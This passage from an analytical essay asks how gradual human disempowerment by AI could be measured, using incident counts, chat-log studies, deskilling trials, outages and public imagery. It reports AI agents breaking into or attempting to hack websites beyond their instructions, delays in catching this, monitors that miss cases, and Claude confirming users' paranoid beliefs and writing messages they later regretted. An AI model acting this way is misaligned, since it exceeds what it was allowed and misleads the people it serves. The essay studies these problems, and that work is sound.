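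A stronger reply is that rogue agents and disempowerment have a common cause. Companies competing to put agents to work quickly hand over tasks faster than they can learn to supervise the agents. This gives agents more chances to do damage and leaves people with less influence over what gets done. An incident would then be an indirect sign of disempowerment, much as a rise in road accidents might be a sign that traffic is growing. The reply is plausible, but it holds only while agents are unreliable. Just as safer cars can reduce accidents while traffic grows, more reliable agents could cause fewer incidents while people continue to lose influence.

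The delays in discovering the break-ins are better evidence of lost control than the break-ins themselves. OpenAI needed weeks to discover what its own agent had done, and no team of people could have read billions of runs. Anthropic also had to use AI to check its records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, so people depended on Claude to show them the cases in which Claude had misbehaved. This resembles agenda control, the power to decide what others consider, though Anthropic also arranged for METR, an independent evaluation group, to examine transcripts itself.

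The time between an agent's action and a person noticing it could therefore be a useful measure, because it would grow as supervision weakened, even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

### Why a count of incidents can mislead

Several organizations keep lists of AI failures. One list, the AI Incident Database, relies largely on news reports and cases that people submit. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. In roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 100 million to 300 million. The database covers many systems besides ChatGPT, so dividing incidents by users would not measure risk. But the comparison shows that the number of incidents can rise while each use of AI becomes safer.

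Disclosure affects the count even more. OpenAI published six cases in September because it had just adopted a policy of publishing them. Most of the 19 incidents it had disclosed by mid-October dated from May or June, but a graph by publication date would make misbehavior appear to surge in the autumn. A company that never searched its records would report no incidents, even if some had occurred.

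Outsiders can find cases that a company has missed or not yet published. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce discovered a crude and unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education website, apparently by OpenAI's agents. Transluce also found activity aimed at other agencies but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI, so it can be hard for outsiders to tell whose agent did something.

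Records of natural disasters have a similar weakness. The number of disasters in EM-DAT, an international database, rose steeply in the late twentieth century, partly because reporting improved. Climate scientists can avoid this problem by using rain gauges and thermometers, which produce a reading every day whether or not there is a disaster. AI companies' logs could serve the same purpose, but they are private.

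Anthropic has published enough to show what a rate would look like. In July it counted six test runs with an intrusion, and the fourth incident brought the total to seven. The rate depends on what those runs are compared with:

| Compared with | Total | Runs with an intrusion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access (July) | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
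| Transcripts that a first scan flagged for signs of internet access (September) | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts scanned (September) | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The last rate is about 2,900 times lower than the first, although Claude had not become safer. The rate fell because Anthropic widened its search to include many records of other kinds of work, in which a break-in was much less likely. Applying the first rate to ordinary use would be equally misleading, because in these tests people had told Claude to attack something and had switched off the usual safeguards.

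Calculating a rate per task would require a fixed definition of an incident, a count of the tasks in which one could have happened, and a measure of how many incidents the search misses. An auditor could measure the misses as at Hill Street and Harbor Road, by hiding invented break-ins among the real transcripts and counting how many the reviewers found. This matters because Anthropic's first search overlooked a whole set of transcripts, and one type of monitor it tested later would have missed the case the company considers most worrying.

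### Good evidence of a different problem

The incidents are easier to attribute than any sign considered so far, because a company's logs can show each step an agent took. They are also highly visible once a company has announced them, because a break-in is easy to understand, but until then they are less visible than a hot summer.

The comparison with extreme weather is surprisingly weak on identifiable harm. The Philadelphia police spoke of "real victims, grieving families", but those families were grieving because of a murder, and the false tip never reached a detective. A worse incident could quickly change this. Dated reports are a start on showing recurrence, but showing a trend would require incident rates from many companies, in a form outsiders could check, beginning before the companies changed how they search for incidents and what they publish.

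AI agents that break their instructions are a less valid sign of disempowerment than extreme weather is of climate change. Engineers cannot stop storms, and heatwaves will keep getting worse as long as the planet keeps warming. But AI companies are working hard to make rogue agents rare, and if they succeed, the incidents could stop even while people continue to lose influence.

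## Do people notice losing judgment or skill to AI?

Someone who lets an AI decide how to answer a difficult email may just feel relieved, unlike someone whose house floods, who knows that something bad has happened. If most people react this way, few victims of gradual disempowerment will complain, and journalists will have hardly anyone to interview. Researchers have begun to look for victims in chat records, surveys and hospitals.

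### What 1.5 million conversations contain

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude's consumer website. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the paper that introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment. In this study, the four researchers looked for three kinds of distortion in individuals. Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest.

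- **Beliefs:** the AI leads her to think the land is degraded scrub, when endangered species live there.
- **Value judgments:** she knows the facts, but without noticing it she gives in to the AI's view that economic needs matter more than the forest.
- **Actions:** she wants to save the forest but is short of time, so she has the AI write her public comment, and the comment doesn't express her position.

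The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone really valued, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor, for example, has this potential because her patients depend on her for medicine and to understand their illness. She actually disempowers them only if she acts against what they consider their best interests.

A small Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on such a short scale.

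Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. But a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1 percent of those about software.

In the typical belief case, Claude emphatically agreed with a suspicion the user already had, for example that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and used words like "CONFIRMED". In the action cases, it often wrote complete messages for users to send to a romantic interest, sometimes telling them how many hours to wait first. Users usually asked for this help and seldom pushed back.

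### "It wasn't me"

Few conversations contained evidence that users had actually been disempowered. In about 720 conversations (0.048 percent), users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in about 270 (0.018 percent), they seemed to have acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own.

The closest thing to first-hand testimony is a group of about 50 cases in which users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. The users often regretted the messages immediately. In one summary, they say things like "It wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Claude wrote these summaries, which keep the users anonymous and use illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations to protect privacy.

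Another group of about 50 had come to believe conspiracy theories and other false stories that Claude had supported. Some had lost money or ended relationships, but most still believed the story and expressed no regret. People who send a bad message may get an angry reply the same evening, but they can hold a false belief for years without anything correcting it.

The true number of people affected is probably higher, because the researchers saw each conversation on its own, and someone who regrets a message may never go back to tell Claude. Single transcripts can also lead to overcounting, since someone who complains right after an argument may decide a week later that the message was fair.

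Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The share was also above average when users had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, probably because many of them had said they regretted it. So people object when they notice a loss, but often they don't notice it, or they like what they are getting. This supports Boudreaux's habit of treating convenience as a warning.

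The ratings are limited evidence because they cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. They also matter because AI companies use people's preferences to train their models. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict those preferences and found that it did not clearly encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

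### A rising line with several explanations

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent.

The share of flagged conversations began to rise at about the time Anthropic released two new models, but the rise took several months, so the release alone can't explain it. Personal topics became more common, but the share also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people who rate conversations may also have changed.

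A change in who leaves ratings could produce the whole trend. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 600 in which they complain about simple errors and 20, or 2 percent, with potential for disempowerment. If a better model then makes fewer errors and 500 of the complaints disappear, the same 20 conversations become 4 percent of the total, even though people are using Claude the same way as before.

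### Why are the heaviest delegators so optimistic?

People who hand over a lot of work to AI seem pleased with the arrangement. In its Economic Index survey, Anthropic asked users how they expected AI to affect their pay, job security, ability to find a new job, sense of meaning, autonomy and contact with other people at work over the next year. It then linked the answers of about 9,700 users to a sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions. Those who delegated whole tasks more often were more optimistic about all six, including their own autonomy.

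Enthusiasm could explain this, since people who love AI are likely to delegate more and to expect good things from it. Anthropic tried to control for that using how long each person had used Claude, and the results barely changed. But someone can be an early user without being an enthusiast, so the adjustment is weak. The survey also left out people with fewer than five sessions in the period, many of whom may have tried delegating and disliked it.

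The benefits may also be real. Of all respondents, 86 percent said AI made them faster and 69 percent said it improved the quality of their work. An officer in the third year of the imagined benefits office could have said the same and been right. But she would have been describing only her own working day, and nobody could have told from her answer who would be writing the eligibility rules five years later.

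Only 10 percent of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 percent. The difference suggests that bystanders may be more willing to report a loss than the people going through it, although losing a job isn't the same as losing influence.

In the survey, about two-thirds of respondents said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated heavily to it said so as often as everyone else. Anthropic concedes that people can lose skills while reporting that they are learning. Researchers have to test people without AI to find out whether they have lost skills.

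### Taking the AI away

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 problems with fractions, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that had access to the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. People who had used the AI solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for those who hadn't. They also skipped more of them, 20 percent compared with 11 percent.

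This comparison was not quite fair because the researchers had excluded participants who solved too few of the early problems, and the AI had helped some weak participants pass. In a second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken without AI, and the gap shrank to 71 versus 77 percent. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

Participants who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers did worse afterwards than those who had asked for hints. They chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across other trials, though their overall results conflict. In one, software engineers who learned a new tool with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz. In another, people given access to an assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without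 AI, with most of the gain among those who had asked it to explain things.

These experiments are better evidence of missed practice than of lost skill, because people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. But they help explain why people might not notice losing skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better on logic puzzles while using AI than they did alone afterwards. Someone who judges her ability by her results with AI won't notice any decline until she has to work without help.

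### Nineteen experienced doctors

A study of Polish doctors looked for the loss of an existing skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of these examinations in which she finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

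In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

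The researchers were surprised, even though Budzyń and Romańczyk worked at one of the four clinics. In an interview published by The Hospitalist, they said they had thought there might be a small effect. Romańczyk suspects that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI, according to Rogelberg (2025) in Fortune. One possible mechanism is that doctors look around the screen less when an AI marks growths for them, as their eye movements showed in an earlier experiment.

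But the patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. That gave the clinics room for people on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. Still, even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it would also make sense if fewer of the new patients had adenomas.

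In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) also doubts that the adjustments removed every difference between the patients. She adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The doctors had almost twice as many patients, so they may have had to hurry.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters:

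| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

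The two studies can both be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, the doctors were still using it on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may wear off after doctors stop using AI. That would be more reassuring for hospitals that can switch it off than for offices that never do.

Even regular use of AI may do no harm. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analyzed 4,712 patients at a Japanese hospital over three years and found no decline in doctors' performance when they worked without AI. A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the study found invasive cancers more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the AI may distract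 doctors with trivial growths. If so, the loss occurs while the AI is on, and comparing doctors' unassisted work before and after they began using AI would not reveal it.

### When the service goes down

Outages take the AI away from everyone at once, without a researcher arranging it. On April 28, 2026, Claude's website was unavailable for 78 minutes, programmers had trouble logging in to Claude Code, and companies that had built Claude into their own software got errors, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026). Schoon's *It's not just you, Claude is down in confirmed partial outage* (2026) reported another partial outage in September.

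People's reactions to AI outages are colorful but not very informative. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reports that a startup founder claimed productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90 percent after a Claude outage on February 24, 2026, which led to more than 4,700 error reports. Other developers described Claude as essential to their work. During an outage in September 2025, programmers joked about having to code "like cavemen". But readers who commented on Slashdot's *Developers Joke About 'Coding Like Cavemen' As AI Service Suffers Major Outage* (2025) said they never used AI to write code, or hadn't noticed the outage.

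None of this shows how much work stopped, or why. A carpenter whose electric saw loses power may take a break because waiting is easier than sawing by hand, even if he still knows how. Likewise, people who stop working during a short AI outage may have lost the skill or may just be waiting. Diaries might help show which, since people can record what they tried to do without the AI and where they got stuck. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of office workers and other professionals who lost access to AI tools.

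An organization could also plan its own outage. Suppose the benefits office switches its system off for one day each year. In the first year, ten officers settle 100 claims correctly, or ten each. In the fifth year, the six remaining officers settle 30 correctly, or five each. The office has lost 70 percent of its ability to work without the system, partly because it has fewer officers and partly because each one settles half as many claims correctly.

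### Regret, lost skill and outages as signs

Outages are the most visible candidate. Everyone using the service notices immediately, as they would a storm, and the company's records confirm what happened. But an outage is not a valid sign of disempowerment, because people can depend on something, such as electricity, without losing influence to it. Like incidents with rogue agents, outages could also become rarer while people depend on AI more.

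Regret is the only one of the three in which people describe a loss of their own judgment. A transcript can show that Claude wrote the message, but not whether the sender would have written something just as hurtful herself. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions for rating conversations, so other companies could repeat the count every year. But they acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the distortions they measured. For example, a benefits officer might understand what was going on and still lose her say in it. Regret also depends on remembering how one used to do things. Because of shifting baselines, people who have always let an AI write their difficult messages may never feel that the words aren't theirs.

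Losing a skill is a valid sign of disempowerment only when people need that skill to stay in control. Sharma and colleagues note that people with GPS can forget how to navigate by the stars without losing any power over where they go. But an officer who can no longer judge a claim can't tell whether the system is right. Randomized experiments can show that AI caused such a loss, but even experts have trouble noticing it. The people it harms are also hard to identify. If the Polish doctors had kept their earlier detection rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients, and nobody knows who those patients are.

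Some professions already measure skill, which gives it one practical advantage as evidence. The Norwegian figures come from a national registry that records what doctors find in routine colonoscopies. Few offices keep a comparable record of how well their staff make decisions.

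## What images or turning points could make the change visible?

A fading skill can't be photographed. Most editors who covered gradual disempowerment in 2026 chose a picture that could have illustrated almost any article about AI.

### A robot, a supervisor and a blank stare

RAND used the image of the child playing Chinese chess against a humanoid robot to illustrate an interview with Boudreaux. In the interview, Boudreaux warned that "there might not be some clear, dramatic moment when we lose it", meaning human agency. A board game does end in such a moment, when one player wins and everyone in the room knows it. The robot also gives viewers a single actor to fear, one they could presumably unplug, whereas the imagined benefits office had no opponent, only a series of reasonable decisions.

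The picture above EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* shows a worker supervising automated equipment. It fits the article's description of an MIT study of more than 20 companies, where workers were supervising more and operating machinery less. But viewers can't tell whether the worker could stop the machines, and the same picture would suit an article about the good jobs AI creates. The caption is more revealing because it labels the picture as AI-generated. Without that label, few readers would have known that someone had delegated the illustration to AI.

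*Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) uses a stock photograph of a man staring blankly at his computer, with no robot. The image at least centers on a person, but his stare could have an ordinary cause, such as waiting for a file to load.

Researchers have objected to the standard pictures of AI for years. Chubb and Çetin (2022), in *We need better AI imagery for better science communication*, list white humanoid robots, glowing brains and blue backgrounds, and argue that such images can hide what people do. The nonprofit collaboration Better Images of AI (2023) adds that pictures of robots "can suggest the presence of robots where there are none" and mask the accountability of the people who develop the technology. Masking accountability matters more here, because a viewer looking out for a robot won't notice the manager who stopped asking officers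 to read refusals.

Better Images of AI opened a free library of alternative pictures in December 2021, according to infoDOCKET's *New Resource* (2021). The European project AI4Media later added 14 images about human labor, power and resource extraction. Better Images of AI based its guide to choosing pictures on a year of workshops and discussions with more than 100 experts. Experts can identify misleading pictures, but their discussions don't show how better ones affect readers' beliefs. An accurate picture of AI also doesn't necessarily show people losing influence. Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* notes that AI is hard to depict without photographs of screens. A loss of influence is even harder to depict because there is no screen to photograph.

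### Data centers and empty desks

Anyone can photograph a data center from the road, and people already protest against them. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, counted $64 billion in American projects that stalled or failed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents mostly complain about noise, water, electricity bills and the loss of farmland. These harms are real and fall on identifiable people, but they don't show whether AI is disempowering anyone, because a data center uses the same land and power whether its computers are used to refuse benefit claims or to help claimants write their appeals.

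A successful protest is evidence against disempowerment, because residents who persuade a county board to reject a project show that they can still overrule some of the richest companies in the world. It would be more worrying if they kept protesting as loudly and never won.

If machines ever compete with families for land or energy, as Duvenaud expects, a photograph of servers on land where a town had wanted houses would show part of the disempowerment itself. It would come too late to be an early warning.

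Emptied offices seem closer to the subject, though they would be ambiguous evidence. Repeat photographs, like Field and Molnia's of Muir Glacier, could show the same room ten years apart, with empty desks where people used to work. But American offices emptied before AI agents could do much office work. Moody's Analytics put the vacancy rate at 19.6 percent at the end of 2023, the highest since at least 1979, and working from home was a major reason. Officials who work from home can have as much authority as they had in the office. Offices can also stay full after people stop using their authority. Officers at the benefits office were still at their desks when they stopped reading refusals, so a photograph from that year would have shown a busy office.

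### The trouble with finding a victim

Charities have long believed that one suffering person moves donors more than statistics do. In 2007 the psychologists Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published a well-known test of this idea. They paid students $5 to fill in a questionnaire, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. One group read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and gave $2.38 on average. Another group read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa and gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of Rokia's story. Psychologists call people's greater willingness to help one specific person the identifiable victim effect.

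Later research has found little or no effect. Lee and Feeley combined 41 results in 2016 and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which means identification explained about 0.25 percent of the variation in how much people helped. In 2023 Maier, Wong and Feldman reported that they had repeated the 2007 study with about 1,000 participants and found no effect.

A news photograph can still move people in a way that a paragraph in an experiment doesn't. In September 2015, newspapers around the world printed a picture of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who had drowned and washed up on a Turkish beach. Slovic and colleagues found that a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees received about a hundred times as many donations per day in the week after the picture appeared as in the week before. The surge faded within weeks, much like Hurricane Ian's effect on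 opinion.

Gradual disempowerment may never produce such a photograph, because it spreads a small loss over everyone. Suppose ten million people each lose 1 percent of their say over how an agency treats them. The total equals 100,000 people losing all of their say, but a reporter couldn't find anyone who had lost that much. She would have to pick someone with an unusually bad experience, such as a claimant whom the system wrongly refused. Readers would then learn about an error, which engineers could fix without giving anyone back their influence. The Post Office drama avoided this problem by showing several victims of one pattern, but each had lost money, a business or their freedom.

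In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon defines slow violence as "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight", such as poisoning by toxic waste or the loss of a forest. Because news organizations prefer to cover explosions, he looks at how writers and activists have made slow harm dramatic. One of his examples is Indra Sinha's novel *Animal's People*, whose narrator walks on all fours because of a gas leak at a chemical factory when he was a baby. Readers can see in his body what the factory did almost twenty years earlier. Another example is the Green Belt Movement, founded in Kenya by Wangari Maathai, whose members drew attention to soil erosion by planting trees together in public.

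Sinha's method is hard to borrow because losing influence doesn't visibly injure the body, as a bent spine does. Maathai's might work better. Claimants could gather at the benefits office on the same day each year and ask for a person who could explain why their claims were refused, and everyone present could see how long it took to find one. Even so, the victims Nixon describes usually know that they are ill and struggle to make others listen, while people who hand decisions to AI may have no complaint.

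### Traces of AI in public language

Language has an advantage over faces and buildings because people kept records of it long before AI could write. In September 2025 the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat mocked colleagues in the House of Commons for saying "I rise to speak", which he took as evidence that ChatGPT had written their speeches. MPs used the phrase before ChatGPT existed, so its presence in a speech doesn't prove that ChatGPT wrote it. A sudden jump in how often MPs use it would be better evidence.

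Dmitry Kobak and colleagues developed this idea into a method and applied it to 15 million summaries of biomedical papers. They used the years before ChatGPT to project how often each word would otherwise have appeared in 2024, then compared that with how often it did appear. The projection is a much simpler counterfactual than a simulated economy. Some words, such as "delves", had become far more common than projected. From these, they estimated in 2025 that at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 summaries had been written or edited with AI. The figure is a minimum because AI-written text doesn't always contain these words.

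The kinds of words that suddenly became common in scientific papers also suggest that AI was the cause. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they were mostly nouns about the disease. After ChatGPT's release, they were mostly verbs and adjectives, which scientists did not need to describe any new discovery.

But an MP who says "delve" may have written her own speech, because people can pick up a style from what they read. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that speakers in academic YouTube videos also began using ChatGPT's characteristic words more often after its release.

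Detection software classifies whole texts rather than single words. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran it on 65,000 English-language web articles published since 2020, and counted an article as AI-written if the software attributed more than half of the text to AI. By that definition, AI-written articles overtook human-written ones in November 2024, and their share then stayed near 50 percent. Ahrefs, another marketing firm, reported that 74 percent of 900,000 web pages new in April 2025 contained at least some detectable AI text, but classed only 2.5 percent of the pages as purely AI-written.

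Graphite also measured its errors. The software wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of articles from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people must have written, and missed 0.6 percent of articles that Graphite had an AI write. Anyone can use these two rates to correct the total:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

If the software flags 50 percent of articles, the true share is (0.50 − 0.042) / (1 − 0.042 − 0.006), or about 48 percent. Errors this small barely change the estimate for the web as a whole, but they can do serious harm to individuals. Suppose AI wrote 20 of the 200 speeches that MPs gave in a week. Software with the same error rates would flag all 20, plus about 8 of the 180 that people wrote. More than a quarter of the MPs it flagged would be wrongly flagged. Speeches are full of set phrases, so the real false alarm rate could be higher.

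Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how much cultural content AI produces, and the web figures come close to measuring that. But the amount AI produces doesn't show how much influence it has. Graphite found that people wrote 86 percent of the articles in Google's search results, so AI may be filling the web with pages that few people see.

Authorship is an even weaker guide to disempowerment in Parliament, where ministers have read out other people's words for generations. An MP who tells an AI what to argue and rejects bad drafts gives up no more control than she would to a speechwriter. She gives up more if she asks it what to think about the bill, even though the resulting speech could be identical.

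### Albania's AI minister

Albania has produced an image of a machine in a position of power. On September 11, 2025, its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI avatar in traditional dress that he called the world's first virtual minister. A week later, the avatar appeared on a screen in parliament, delivering the argument that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", as Semini (2025) reported in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. Rama promised that Diella would oversee government purchasing and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to the Tirana Times.

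Diella apparently makes no decisions. It started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians use a government website, and it is technically still one, according to Shehu (2026) in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. The president's decree made Rama responsible for it. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister has no basis in the constitution, because a minister has to be a person who can answer to citizens.

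The system meant to handle tenders didn't exist when Rama discussed it at a press conference in 2026, no later than mid-May. According to a transcript from the Albanian Government, he said experts had written 450 pages of specifications, the World Bank had approved them, and construction could begin. The system would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers and evaluate their bids, and people could review the whole process manually if anyone objected. Rama described all this as Diella's future work. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, understood that the government would buy a different AI system for this work, and called the announcement of Diella "border-line PR communication".

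Since then, news about Diella has mostly been about people. Anila Bisha, the actor who provided its face and voice, sued for €1 million. She says she agreed to their use for a year in the chatbot but never for a minister, and strangers now call her "Minister Diella". The government rejects her claim. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors have also accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The tenders did not include Diella's own development, and prosecutors had not indicted anyone by mid-August. ABC Color's article on the avatar's first anniversary, *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), focused on the scandal.

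So far, then, Diella is a stunt that symbolizes AI disempowerment but isn't evidence of it. If Bisha is right, she lost control of her own image to the government, not to an AI.

Diella could become evidence if the procurement system goes into use and Albania publishes how often officials depart from its rankings. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), Rama said at the United Nations in September 2026 that Diella was not meant to transfer sovereignty from people to machines, and that every public decision needs a human institution and a named person who can answer for it. This is a useful standard, but an official's name on a decision doesn't prove that the official made it.

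Albania's government also plans to give 83 members of parliament an AI assistant each by the end of 2026, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*. These assistants are harder to photograph than the appointment of the world's first AI minister, but they probably matter more. They would summarize sessions that members missed and suggest what to say in debates. A legislator who relied on those summaries would not know what they left out. This is agenda control, and it would happen every working day, while the minister's appointment was a single event.

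### Five yeses and a no

People like firsts partly because they give a slow change a date. A designer can get the same effect from ordinary figures by choosing a cutoff. Suppose an agency records the share of its decisions that a human reads before they take effect:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that a human read | 92% | 85% | 77% | 68% | 59% | 48% |
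| Did a human read most of them? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did a human read at least three-quarters? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Most people would find five yeses and a no easier to remember than six percentages, and experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that the change would also seem larger. But the share fell by 44 points over the period, and 33 of those points were lost while the answer was still yes. The share fell 11 points in the final year, only slightly more than the 9 points it fell the year before. Someone who saw only the yeses and the no might look for a cause in year 6, when nothing special had happened.

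A lake that freezes is different because ice forms at a physical threshold, and people can skate only once the lake has crossed it. When the agency's share falls from 51 to 49 percent, its staff and claimants notice no difference, just as nothing happened in the economy when labor's share of income fell below half. Fifty percent is a convention, and the date of the turning point depends on the cutoff chosen. A cutoff of 75 percent moves it from year 6 to year 4.

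Sampling error can also shift the date. If an auditor estimated the 48 percent from a random sample of 200 decisions, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 41 to 55 percent, so the true share in year 6 might still be above half. If the share then rose to 51 percent, a newspaper could report that humans were back in charge because of a three-point change.

Institutions, like ice, have some real thresholds. One is a third AI seat on the five-member benefits panel, which would give AI a majority. Another is the point at which an office no longer has anyone who can judge a claim without the system. A yes-or-no display of whether an office has such a person would be accurate, but it might stay at yes until the last capable officer retired. Viewers would also need the falling percentages to see that loss coming.

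### How the pictures and turning points do on the five tests

| | Attribution | Validity | Visibility | Identifiable harm | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pictures | None | None | High | None | None |
| Data centers | Good for AI's use of land and power | Poor | High | Neighbors, from noise and higher bills | Good |
| Emptied offices | Poor, because remote work looks the same | Poor | High | Staff who lost jobs, if any did | Good |
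| AI phrases and AI-written pages | Good for large collections, poor for one text | Poor | Low until someone counts them | None | Good while detectors keep up with AI |
| Diella | Poor, because it apparently decides nothing | Poor | High | One actor, over her likeness | None |
| Share of decisions a human reads | Needs a comparison with work before AI | Fair | High as a yes or no | None by itself | Good |

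The subjects that photograph best are weak evidence of disempowerment because a camera records objects, and influence is a relation between what people want and what an institution does. Two offices with the same desks and number of staff can differ completely in who controls the decisions.

The share of decisions that a human reads comes closer to that relation, though a person can read a decision without checking it. The officers at Harbor Road could have read every draft and still caught only 2 of the 20 planted errors. A photographer could take a picture of the same officer at the same desk every year and print the number of planted errors she caught underneath. The pictures would draw attention to the number, which would be the evidence.
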